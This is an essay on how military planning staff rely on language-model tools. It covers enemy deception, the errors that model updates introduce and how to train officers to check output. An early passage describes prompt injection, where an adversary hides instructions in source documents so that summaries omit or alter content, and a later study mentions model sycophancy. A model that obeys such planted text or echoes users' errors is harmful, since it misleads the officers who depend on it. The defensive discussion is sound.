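A planning officer who uses a language model for intelligence summaries usually has more than a minute, but she also faces new conditions and enemy deception. In war, reports come in late, with gaps, and from units whose habits she doesn't know. An enemy can also plant false material in the documents the model summarizes.

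The simplest deception is a false report that the model summarizes accurately. An officer trained to compare the summary with its source will find that they match and pass the summary on, because this check doesn't test whether the report itself is true. If several documents repeat the false claim, the model may accurately write that multiple sources support it, and a reader of the summary can't see that they all go back to one origin.

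An enemy can also target the model instead of the reader through prompt injection, which means hiding text in a document that the model treats as an instruction. This can make a summary leave out or change what a document says, so comparing the summary with the full document has a better chance of exposing the attack. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, notes that the US defense authorization act for 2026 lists prompt injection and model tampering among the threats that a new department-wide security policy must address.

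Such a policy can make tools harder to attack, but it can't determine whether a genuine-looking report is true. People still have to judge that, and using a model may weaken their judgment, as it did in Zhi and colleagues' experiment when people had plenty of time. No opponent in that experiment was adapting the documents to the tool, so the results don't show how much worse people would do against deliberate deception.

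### Why exercises make cues look dependable

Exercise writers decide where the enemy is and then write reports that lead a competent staff to that location. Agreement between reports is therefore a sign of truth in an exercise because the writers designed the reports that way. An officer who sees the 95% figure in training learns something about how scenarios are written, but perhaps not much about war.

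Exercise data are also cleaner than wartime data. An exercise script is unlikely to include an air-defense battery that arrives before its radios, as the one that shot down the Tornado did. An opposing force that tries to beat the headquarters may not have orders to deceive the headquarters' software.

Repetition then makes the script a habit. The Army board that investigated the Patriot shootdowns criticized training for its "rote drills", and Hawley adds that crews believed they were ready for combat because they were good at the routines. Training was also narrow. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills operators needed to track other aircraft.

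Exercises sometimes reveal that a cue is bad. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the main IFF system had performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An exercise can improve people's judgment only if someone recognizes such a failure as evidence about the cue and tells the people who rely on that cue.

US policy now pushes for more AI in exercises. A January 2026 memorandum from the Secretary of War, which Courtney quotes, orders a funding review for exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. More practice with AI tools is useful, but if nobody attacks the tools during the exercise, staff will get more experience with cues that always work.

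### Exercising against an opponent who targets the tool

One remedy is to have the opposing team try to deceive the AI and the staff who use it. Courtney recommends that operational testing include security tests by simulated attackers, which would show how well the tool withstands attacks. Running the same attacks during a staff exercise would show whether officers notice them.

The rate of deception matters as much as its presence. If the exercise enemy plants reports on 20% of questions, officers will learn that agreement is a bad sign. If the real enemy plants them on only 2%, agreed answers will be right 90% of the time, and those officers will reject a lot of good intelligence. The organizers should therefore vary the rate between exercises, include some exercises with no deception, and score how often staff reject true answers as well as how often they accept false ones. They could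 also teach that agreement is normally informative because the sources are independent. An officer who understands this can ask where each report came from, whatever the current rate of deception.

A second remedy is to vary the failures. Hawley reports that the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot training to include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017), published by the Army Research Institute, describes one attempt to train this kind of judgment. Soldiers worked through the decisions in an imaginary air battle on desktop computers, without a simulation of Patriot's classified functions. They rated themselves significantly better afterwards in six of 11 areas. This is encouraging about the format, but self-ratings can't show that the soldiers would catch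 a misclassified aircraft.

The third is to take the tool away without warning. An officer who has to finish an intelligence summary by hand finds out whether she still can. She also has to read the reports herself, so she may notice that three of them share the same odd phrase. Some of these drills may be worth running at night, because tired students in the sleep-loss experiment struggled when they had to manage faults by hand again. No study has tested whether these drills improve people's reliance on the tool once it returns.

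One objection to relying on exercises is that they cannot include the real surprises of war, because organizers can plan only for what they anticipate. A surprise they do include also stops being one once every crew has rehearsed it. Patriot's history after 2003 gives the objection some support. The Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its training and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications. It also introduced a setting that requires an operator's consent before the system fires. Yet in a 2006 test of upgraded software, Hawley's team still saw mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft far too often. Hawley wrote in 2017 that such errors continued in tests, especially when events went off-script. Training time had not increased much, so these results may reflect too little practice as well as the wrong kind.

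The objection is weaker than it sounds, because many events that surprise people in wartime could have been anticipated by others. *Machine Failing* treats the ghost tracks as fairly unpredictable, but the risk of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile had already shown up in tests, so an exercise could have included it. Something similar may be true of the US cruiser Gettysburg, which shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, hours after its strike group first attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* mentions, among many other problems, that the Houthis responded earlier than the crew had expected, and an exercise can easily include an early attack.

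The experimental evidence is divided on whether training prepares people for unforeseen surprises. Stress training carried over to new situations, but exposure to one kind of failure did not. A headquarters could test its own training by leaving one type of deception out of every course and using it only in the final exercise. If trained staff catch it no more often than untrained staff do, they have learned to recognize only the specific tricks they were taught, and the training will need constant updates from intelligence on what the enemy is doing.

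## What a model update does to learned trust

Replacing a language model with a better one also changes which answers are wrong. The planning officer learned to check the movement tables, where the old model made its errors, but the new model makes them in the summaries, which she trusts. It can therefore mislead her even if she has forgotten nothing and still checks as she learned to.

### Compatible updates and negative flips

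A new version of a program is backward compatible if whatever worked with the old version still works. In two 2019 papers, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues applied this idea to people who take advice from an AI. They call an update compatible with a particular user if the new model is right in every case where the old model was right and the user trusted it. A developer with thousands of users can't track what each of them trusts, so the papers also define a stricter standard: the new model must be right wherever the old one was.

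Few updates meet that standard, so they measure how close an update comes to it:

compatibility score = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right

A score of 1 means that the update added no new errors. A case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as follows:

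negative flip rate = negative flips ÷ cases the old model gets right

If C is the compatibility score and F is the negative flip rate, then F = 1 − C. Some published negative flip rates divide by all cases rather than only those the old model got right, which gives a lower figure for the same update.

### How a better model can lead to more missed errors

Suppose the old model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 950. If the new model gets 4% of those 900 cases wrong, there are 36 negative flips, and the compatibility score is 864 ÷ 900, or 0.96. Of the new model's 50 errors, 36 are therefore in cases where users had learned to trust the AI, and only 14 are in cases the old model also got wrong.

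Before the update, an officer who knew the tool's weak spots perfectly and checked only those 100 cases missed no errors. If she keeps checking the same cases after the update, she misses 36 errors, even though the tool's total errors have halved. The table shows how the number of missed errors depends on the flip rate when the new model makes 50 errors.

| Negative flip rate | Compatibility score | Errors she catches | Errors she misses |
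|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 50 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 41 | 9 |
| 4% | 0.96 | 14 | 36 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 5 | 45 |

At a flip rate of 4%, her old knowledge is still more useful than checking 100 cases at random, which would catch only five errors on average. At 5%, it is no better than random checking.

The update may also lead her to check less, because she used to find an error every time she checked and now finds none in 86 out of 100 checks. If she has stopped checking the old weak spots and rejects all the model's answers there, 86 out of every 100 answers she rejects are now correct.

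### The assembly-line experiment

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates with a game in which online workers inspected boxes on an assembly line. In each round, an AI assistant labeled a box as defective or not. The player could accept the label or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The researchers set the true labels at random, so nobody could become good at spotting defects. Players could only learn from their scores which boxes the assistant got wrong, such as blue squares.

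At first the assistant was right 80% of the time. A player who always accepted its labels would break even on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. A player who knew exactly when it was wrong could accept only the correct labels and earn an average of 3.2 cents a round.

The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75 the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85% for three groups:

- For one group, the assistant kept the same weak spot but made fewer errors.
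- Another group got a compatible update that narrowed the weak spot, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares.
- The remaining group got an incompatible update, after which the assistant failed on some boxes it had previously labeled correctly.

The compatible updates improved players' results. Players who received the incompatible update did worse than those who kept the old, less accurate assistant, because they had to learn the assistant's weak spots again. Their performance dropped after the update and then stabilized.

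The payoffs help explain why a more accurate assistant could do harm. A player who already knew the old assistant's weak spots could earn at most 0.2 cents more a round after the update, for a total of 3.4 cents, and only if she knew the new assistant perfectly. But each new error she accepted cost her four times what a correct label earned.

Staff officers would probably take longer to recover than the players did, because they seldom get such immediate feedback. The errors of the players' assistant also depended on a few visible features, whereas a language model's errors are rarely that simple or consistent. Bansal and colleagues found that people learned an AI's error patterns more easily when the errors were consistent and fewer features defined them.

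They also measured compatibility for two kinds of classifier that were ordinary at the time, training them on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. The retrained versions performed better on every task, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, a retrained program for predicting hospital deaths got wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the programs were very simple and the increase in training data was extreme.

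### How often language models lose correct answers

Sheng and Lu provide more recent figures from six pairs of old and new models in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, which they compared on six benchmarks. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are small by current standards. The table leaves out the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which Sheng and Lu treat separately because the new model was so much stronger.

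| Benchmark | Change in accuracy, in points | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA (multiple choice, hard science) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
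| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

The high rates on multiple-choice questions partly reflect lucky guesses. The models did little better than chance on GPQA, and a model that guesses correctly among four options has a three-in-four chance of being wrong if it guesses again. The flips on multiple-choice questions were also concentrated among answers in which the old model had little confidence.

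The lowest rate is more relevant to reliance because it comes from a model good enough to trust. Qwen2.5 solved about nine in ten of the school mathematics problems, and Qwen3 scored 3.1 percentage points higher. Qwen3 failed only 2.6% of the problems Qwen2.5 had solved, but those 31 problems made up more than a third of Qwen3's errors.

If software could predict flips, it could warn the officer about them. Sheng and Lu tested several measures, including the new model's confidence and the difference between the two versions' probabilities for the same text. Confidence worked best on multiple choice and simpler mathematics, while comparing the versions helped most often on harder mathematics and programming.

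Even the better measures lose much of their value in practice. On MMLU-Pro, when Sheng and Lu looked only at questions the old model had answered correctly, confidence was lower for a flipped answer than for an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time. Staff at a headquarters wouldn't know which questions those were, and without that information the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% by chance.

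Sheng and Lu needed access to the models' internal workings, so they couldn't test commercial ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) covers successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash and Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT Mini and Nano, which are the developers' cheaper models rather than their strongest, as well as Qwen and Llama models. Each model graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted a grade as correct if it matched a human's exactly. The task resembles deciding which reports bear on a commander's question.

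They call a lost correct answer a regression and describe their regression rates as shares of the old model's correct judgments, but their numbers are consistent only if the rates are shares of all judgments. GPT-4o Mini was right at most 60% of the time with the simpler prompt, so losing 28% of its correct answers would have lowered its accuracy by at most 17 points. Its accuracy fell by at least 20 points. The last column below converts the rates to Sheng and Lu's definition.

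| Update | Prompt | Change in accuracy on two test sets, in points | Correct answers lost, share of all judgments | Approximate negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | Simple | +1.6, −0.4 | 2.3% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | Simple | +7.3, +3.1 | 5.7% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash | Simple | +4.9, +9.1 | 4.8% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash | Rubric | +7.4, +1.2 | 11.5% | 23% |
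| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Simple | +13.0, +16.9 | 6.7% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Simple | −15.4, −10.7 | 22.6% | 38% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Simple | −20.2, −21.6 | 28.0% | 48% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Rubric | +6.1, +1.0 | 11.5% | 25% |

Moving from one Gemini Flash version to the next lost few correct answers, but bigger jumps could lose many. The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. GPT-5 Mini did much worse than its predecessor with a simple prompt, but slightly better with one that broke the judgment down into a rubric. A headquarters with saved prompts for routine products would therefore have to retest them with each new model.

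These rates probably overstate how often an update would mislead an officer. A grade of 2 instead of 3 counts as a lost answer, even though people can reasonably disagree about such grades. Some of the smallest rates may also reflect variation between runs of the same model. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini tests three times and found that overall accuracy barely changed, but individual answers could still have changed between runs.

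An update can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash models in cases where the older model was right and the newer one was wrong, and they checked 50 of its verdicts by hand. With the simple prompt, the newer model's most common fault (31.3%) was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail. With the rubric, in 18.3% of cases the newer model reasoned soundly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. An officer who had learned to trust answers that came with sound reasoning would accept those wrong grades.

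A tool's errors can change even when its language model stays the same. Many tools search a collection of documents and pass the results to the model. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures negative flips, where a previously correct answer becomes wrong, after a developer replaces only the search component. An officer who checked only the model's version number would miss this change.

### Whether users notice an update

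People can't adjust to an update they haven't noticed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked online participants to find matches for historical portraits among photos retrieved by facial recognition software. Each person did eight searches without being told which of two Microsoft models, from 2017 and 2021, the researchers had assigned to each search. Participants had difficulty noticing when the model changed, which the researchers had not expected. In a two-week diary study, ten experienced users of a photo-identification website could switch between the two models themselves and formed differing theories of how the models worked.

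People who don't notice that a model has changed may keep trusting it after it gets worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study in which users often kept trusting the model even when an update reduced its performance.

A user who notices that an updated model answers differently may still not know which version is right. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts can't say why the two versions differ. His example is a doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. She may assume that the newer model's answer is better, which is often true but not in the cases that matter here.

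Hatherley argues that human advisers also change their minds but can explain why. A user can also ask a language model why its answer changed, but the new version may have no record of what the old one would have answered, and a fluent explanation could be as wrong as the answer.

### Errors that stay with the user

An update can fix a model's mistake after its users have already learned to make it themselves. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) asked 86 medical students to classify images of tissue samples for a fictitious disease. Each sample was a grid of dark and light cells, and the students only had to judge which color predominated. Half of them saw advice from a simulated AI on the first 60 samples. The advice was right on 50 but wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Nobody received feedback. Everyone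 then classified 25 more samples without advice.

While the AI was advising them, students misclassified 35% of the samples on which it was wrong, compared with 1% in the group without AI. After the advice stopped, they still misclassified 26% of such samples, compared with 1% in the group without AI. On samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where neither answer was correct, students who had used the AI also gave the answer that matched its mistake 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the others.

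About three quarters of the extra errors remained after the AI was removed, in a task that students without AI found easy. The second part followed directly after the first, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last for days or months. It also didn't test replacing the faulty AI with a corrected one, whose good advice might have helped the students unlearn the mistake.

Users could also reject a corrected model's answers because of a mistake they learned from the old version. Suppose the old version always left refueling halts out of road-movement tables, and after a year of using it an officer expects a certain march to take five hours. The new version includes the halts and gives six and a half. If she checks that answer against her own rough estimate, which is otherwise a good habit, she may change the right figure to the wrong one. Users can keep such errors after the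 model is fixed, so the notice announcing the fix should also say what the old version got wrong and for how long.

### Training models to keep their correct answers

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. A model normally learns by adjusting itself to reduce a penalty for wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty that applies only to cases the old model got right:

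total penalty = penalty for all errors + λ × penalty for new errors

The weight λ sets how much compatibility matters. Raising λ gives fewer new errors but eventually lowers accuracy. In their tests on the three prediction tasks, the first gains in compatibility lowered accuracy only slightly, and later ones lowered it more. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, but this tends to copy the old model's mistakes along with its successes.

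Later methods face similar limits. Some researchers cap the negative flip rate or combine several models, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reduces flips in image classifiers that learn new categories, but may leave them less accurate on the new ones. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives more weight to the kinds of cases a particular user handles. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average, but the gain varied widely between users.

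Armed forces that use commercial models have little control over this. A developer might keep flips rare across all its customers' requests and still introduce many in movement tables, which few customers ask for. The defense department could supply test cases from staff work and ask developers to report flips on them, even if it can't change how they train their models.

### Keeping the old model for some cases

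Another remedy is to keep the old model and use it where the new one seems likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tried this on three combinations of update and benchmark by sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one combination, but it stayed level in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third because the old model got some answers wrong that the new one would have got right. They chose the risk measures with hindsight, so a real system might do worse.

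Going back entirely to the old model usually makes little sense after a successful update. Yu and colleagues found that upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 changed 6.7% of all judgments from correct to incorrect, while going back did so for 21.8%.

A headquarters could make more use of the old model by comparing its answers with the new model's. In the example of 1,000 cases, exactly one of the two models is right in 122 cases, of which 36 are negative flips and 86 are errors that the update fixed. An officer who checked every disagreement would catch all 36 flips and miss at most the 14 errors that both models make. She would make 22 more checks than before, and her missed errors would fall from 36 to 14 or fewer. The method suits figures, dates and place names better than prose, because two good summaries can differ in every sentence. It also requires running two models, and works only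 until the developer retires the old one.

### Telling users what changed

The simplest remedy is to tell users that the model has been updated. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites a study in which such a notice helped repair people's trust after failures. But repaired trust isn't necessarily calibrated, because the notice doesn't show users whether the failures have stopped or where new ones might occur.

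Hatherley considers more informative notices, which he calls update cards, that would list changes in a model's accuracy, limits and biases. He doubts that such general information would help with a specific decision, and warns that frequent cards could overload people. He also considers explanations of why the old and new versions gave different answers in two similar cases, but these would only approximate the models' reasoning and could make people overconfident.

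Concrete examples could avoid some of these problems. A headquarters could keep 100 old staff products with known answers, run both versions on them and show officers which answers went from right to wrong. If the old model got 90 right and the new one had a 4% chance of getting each of those wrong, officers would see three or four new errors on average, with about a 97% chance of seeing at least one. That would show that the model had changed, but would hardly be enough to identify a new weak spot. At a rate of 1%, the test would find no new errors about 40% of the time. The test set should therefore concentrate on the products where a mistake would do the most harm. Aviation has more experience with training people on the differences between versions, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows that such training can leave out important changes.

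Officers also need to learn which old weaknesses the update has fixed, but people are slow to revise their beliefs about a model. Biswas and colleagues suggest displaying a running record of how many of the model's answers in a session were correct. That record should be reset to zero after an update, because the old version's successes are weak evidence of where the new one fails.

### When a better model is worth the disruption

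A sufficiently better model may be worth having even if it surprises people. In the school mathematics results, for example, Gemma 2 got 32 problems wrong that its predecessor had solved, but it solved around 500 that its predecessor had not, and accuracy rose from about 50% to 85%. The update also put little trust at risk, since nobody should have relied on a model that failed half the time.

The advantage is less clear when the old model was already good and people knew its faults, and those who knew them best have the most to lose from an incompatible update. An update can't increase the number of errors a person misses if the new model makes fewer errors in total than she used to miss. Suppose a trained officer catches 70% of the old model's 100 errors and misses 30. After an update to 950 correct answers in 1,000, she misses about 40 errors, made up of all 36 flips and about four of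 the 14 remaining old errors. A model with fewer than 30 errors in 1,000 cases would leave her better off even if she missed every one. An untrained colleague who used to miss 60 errors would gain from either update, since even the weaker model makes only 50.

The time between updates also matters, because the losses from relearning come before the gains. Suppose a player in the assembly-line game knows the assistant's weak spots perfectly, and an update then flips 5% of its correct labels. Until she learns the new weak spots, her average earnings fall from 3.2 to 2.4 cents a round. If that takes 25 rounds, she loses 20 cents. If the updated assistant is 85% accurate, she then earns 0.2 cents more per round than before the update and needs 100 rounds to make up the loss. If it is 95% accurate, she earns 0.6 cents more and needs about 33 rounds. If another incompatible update arrives before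 then, she may never recover the loss.

Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an article about Bansal and colleagues' work, says that when compatibility with the old model would reduce accuracy too much, developers should explain to users how the model has changed. A headquarters could adopt the new model at once for correspondence, where a few unexpected errors do little harm. For fuel tables and orders, it could require full checks, or a comparison with the old version, until its officers have seen enough of the new model's mistakes to know where to check for errors.

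## Learning a tool's weak spots or learning to check in general

The update misled the planning officer because her course had taught her where one version of one model goes wrong. It could instead have taught her a checking habit, a way of verifying AI output without relying on knowledge of a particular tool's weak spots. For example, she could open the source of every fuel figure before an order goes out. Course hours are limited, so designers must decide how much of each to teach.

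### What each goal takes for granted

Teaching weak spots makes sense only if the model's errors cluster in kinds of cases that people can recognize. Someone has to find those clusters, and officers have to remember them and notice when a case in their own work fits. Officers then need a way to get the right answer without the model, and the pattern has to last long enough to make the lesson worthwhile. If all of this holds, officers can find errors with very few checks. In the example of 1,000 cases, an officer who knew the old model's weak spots perfectly found an error with every check, whereas she would have needed ten checks per error if she had checked at random.

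Checking habits depend less on the particular model than knowledge of its weak spots does. An officer can check a new model's answers against source documents just as she checked the old one's, so the habit still works after an update. But it demands more of her, because she has to think of checking when nothing looks wrong, have time to do it, and recognize an error when she sees it. She also spends that time on every case the habit covers, and the model's answer is right in most of them.

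### How simple an error pattern must be

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used their assembly-line game to find out which error patterns people can learn. They hired 25 online workers for each version.

Players did better when one rule described the assistant's errors (such as "red and square") than when two rules did (such as "red and square, or small and circle"). They did worse when the boxes had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

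This learning can be slow, as one player's record shows. The assistant failed on all small circles, but she first learned to distrust only small red ones and then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes before round 45. Bansal and colleagues call a belief like hers over-fitted, because it leaves out some of the cases where the tool fails. An over-generalized belief also includes cases where the tool works, as when a player distrusts every small shape. An officer could make either mistake about movement tables, by doubting only the fuel totals for trucks or by doubting every number.

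Players also had more trouble learning when the assistant's failures were less consistent. When it failed on only 70% or 85% of the boxes that fit the rule and never on the others, players still improved with practice, though more slowly. When it failed on 85% of the boxes that fit and 15% of those that didn't, only about half the players chose the best action, and that share barely rose. Following the rule would still have earned players money, but accepting a label on a box that didn't fit earned an average of only 1 cent instead of 4. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to screen out careless ones, so people in general may learn such patterns less well than these results suggest.

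A language model makes some errors that fit no pattern its users know, as did the version that players failed to learn, though a good model makes far fewer of them. Officers are therefore unlikely to learn a model's weak spots from experience alone.

### Telling people where a model fails

Written rules about when to trust an AI could spare officers from learning by trial and error. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues used software to find the kinds of cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and turn them into short rules. They then taught the rules to people who had to spot traffic lights in blurred road photographs. These people were right 82.6% of the time and took 5.9 seconds per photograph, compared with 77.2% and 7.8 seconds for people who had the AI but no rules.

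The same method had no effect when people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Accuracy was 74.4% with the rules and 75.0% without. People working alone got 52.8% of the questions right and the model alone got 72.9%, so even when people knew to doubt the model, they often had no better answer of their own.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reused those questions and rules but asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lesson, 18 of 20 participants were better at anticipating the AI's failures, and the improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). However, everyone judged the same questions twice and there was no untrained group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions again.

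People also applied the rules where they didn't belong. The share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think participants matched these questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. An officer who learns that a model confuses enemy units with similar names might likewise start rejecting every summary that names a unit.

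In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong displayed a warning next to each case that fit a known weak spot, such as a note that the AI was right on only 20% of cases of that type. Participants therefore didn't have to match cases to weak spots themselves. The 225 participants judged hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. People with the AI and the warnings did significantly better than people with no AI in two of the three tasks, but they did not do significantly better than people with the AI alone in any task.

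The warnings helped people correct the AI on two kinds of woodpecker, which they could tell apart by looking. They didn't help with fake reviews, where people knew the AI was probably wrong but couldn't tell a fake review from a real one. More consistently, people relied on the AI more in cases without a warning. That is useful while the warnings cover all of the AI's weak spots, but after an update it could lead officers to accept new errors more readily.

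### Which patterns are worth teaching

Even a pattern that people can learn may not be worth a lesson. Stringham and colleagues judge patterns by two measures:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit it

They treated an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, as high enough to teach, but noted that a lower ratio may be enough where mistakes have serious consequences. In a set of school mathematics problems covering 49 skills, excluding one outlier, five skills met this threshold for GPT-3.5 and together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one skill met it for the stronger GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2% of its errors. Both models are old, and comparing two models can't establish a trend, but the results suggest that better models may leave trainers with less to teach.

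In the 1,000-case example, the old weak spots covered all of the old model's errors. After the update, they cover 14 of the updated model's 50 errors, or 28%, and their error ratio is 14 ÷ 86, or 0.16. They therefore no longer meet the standard for a pattern worth teaching.

Someone then has to find the new pattern. Stringham and colleagues tested whether software could recover patterns they already knew about, scoring each description from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the known pattern. Mozannar and colleagues' method scored at most 3.25. A simpler method, which gave GPT-4o the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, scored between about 2.9 and 4.5. A score of 3 often meant that the description left out something important, so a headquarters would still need a person to test a new rule before teaching it.

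### Getting people to check without a warning sign

People with a general habit of checking don't need to look for patterns in a tool's errors, but something still has to prompt them to check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a model's answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. One of those who checked selectively explained, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct." A wrong fuel figure in a well-written order may not seem strange. Sánchez thinks fluent, assured language could make people more likely to accept wrong advice, though none of the studies in that review tested this directly.

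General warnings about AI had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin reviewed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. In another, a warning made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

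Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, trying to verify it, succeeding, and acting on the result. Most of the studies measured only people's final reliance on the AI, so when a warning failed, it is often unclear which of these steps went wrong. Blanchard and colleagues consider descriptions of where a model fails more promising, and cite the bird and review experiment as evidence that these improve error detection in three domains. This claim overstates the result, since people overrode significantly more errors in only one group of cases.

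Explaining how a model works may even lead people to catch fewer of its errors. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), Rismani, Blodgett and Liao gave 48 people different descriptions of a writing assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Those who read about how it worked understood it better and found it more usable, but left more grammatical errors in their letters. So students who learn how language models work, in a course like the Army staff college's elective, won't necessarily check the models' output.

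### Two attempts to teach a general habit

Practice may work better than warnings. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The pupils practiced judging whether a prompt (the request typed into the model) suited its purpose and whether the answer met that purpose, and deciding what to do if it didn't. Two days later they solved six science problems with a model's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the researchers had secretly left important information out of half the prompts.

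| Measure | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils' judgments of whether an answer was correct were also more closely related to the quality of the prompt. The workshop may not have made them better at telling good prompts from bad ones, because the two groups did not differ significantly in that ability. Part of the explanation may be that they had become more reluctant to accept any suggestion. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act on a problem they had noticed.

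The results are encouraging because the habit carried over to science problems that students had not practised in the workshop. But the school's timetable determined which classes took part, so other differences between the classes could explain some of the effect. Neither the workshop nor the test covered checking facts against outside sources, which is the habit an officer needs most.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* tested training meant to stop a model from agreeing with its user's mistakes. All 60 participants watched a video on AI literacy that covered this tendency. Then 28 learned five general tips for writing prompts, and the other 32 learned five that were more specific, such as leaving out their own assumptions and asking for criticism and evidence. Everyone did the survival-ranking exercise with GPT-4o before and after the training.

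The specific advice didn't improve final rankings or reduce the share of people's wrong items that the model carried over. The model did become less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had. The odds were about a quarter as high, after allowing for changes in the other group. The participants had therefore learned to write prompts that led the model to copy their rankings less closely. Since both groups had learned about the problem, the experiment can't show whether general AI literacy helps compared with no training.

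Neither habit experiment tested people months later or deliberately switched them to a new model, and the experiments on weak spots didn't either.

| Study | Delay before the test | New task | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | None | No, new cases of the same task | No |
| Cabrera and colleagues | None, warnings stayed on screen | No | No |
| Stringham and colleagues | None | No, the same questions | No |
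| Clerc and colleagues | Two days | Yes | Not by design |
| *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* | None reported | New scenarios of the same kind | No |

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for longer. Over four weeks, people judged claims more accurately while a chatbot helped them, but their accuracy without it declined. They had received help with checking rather than training in it, so the result doesn't show that checking habits fade. It does suggest that an officer who asks one model to check another's work won't learn to check it herself by doing so.

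### What each strategy costs after an update

The experiments don't establish which kind of training is better, but the 1,000-case example shows the drawbacks each would have if 36 of the new model's 50 errors were outside the old model's weak spots. The table assumes the officer recognizes every error she checks.

| What she checks | Checks | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old weak spots | 100 | 14 | 36 |
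| The old weak spots and a random tenth of the rest | 190 | About 18 | About 32 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
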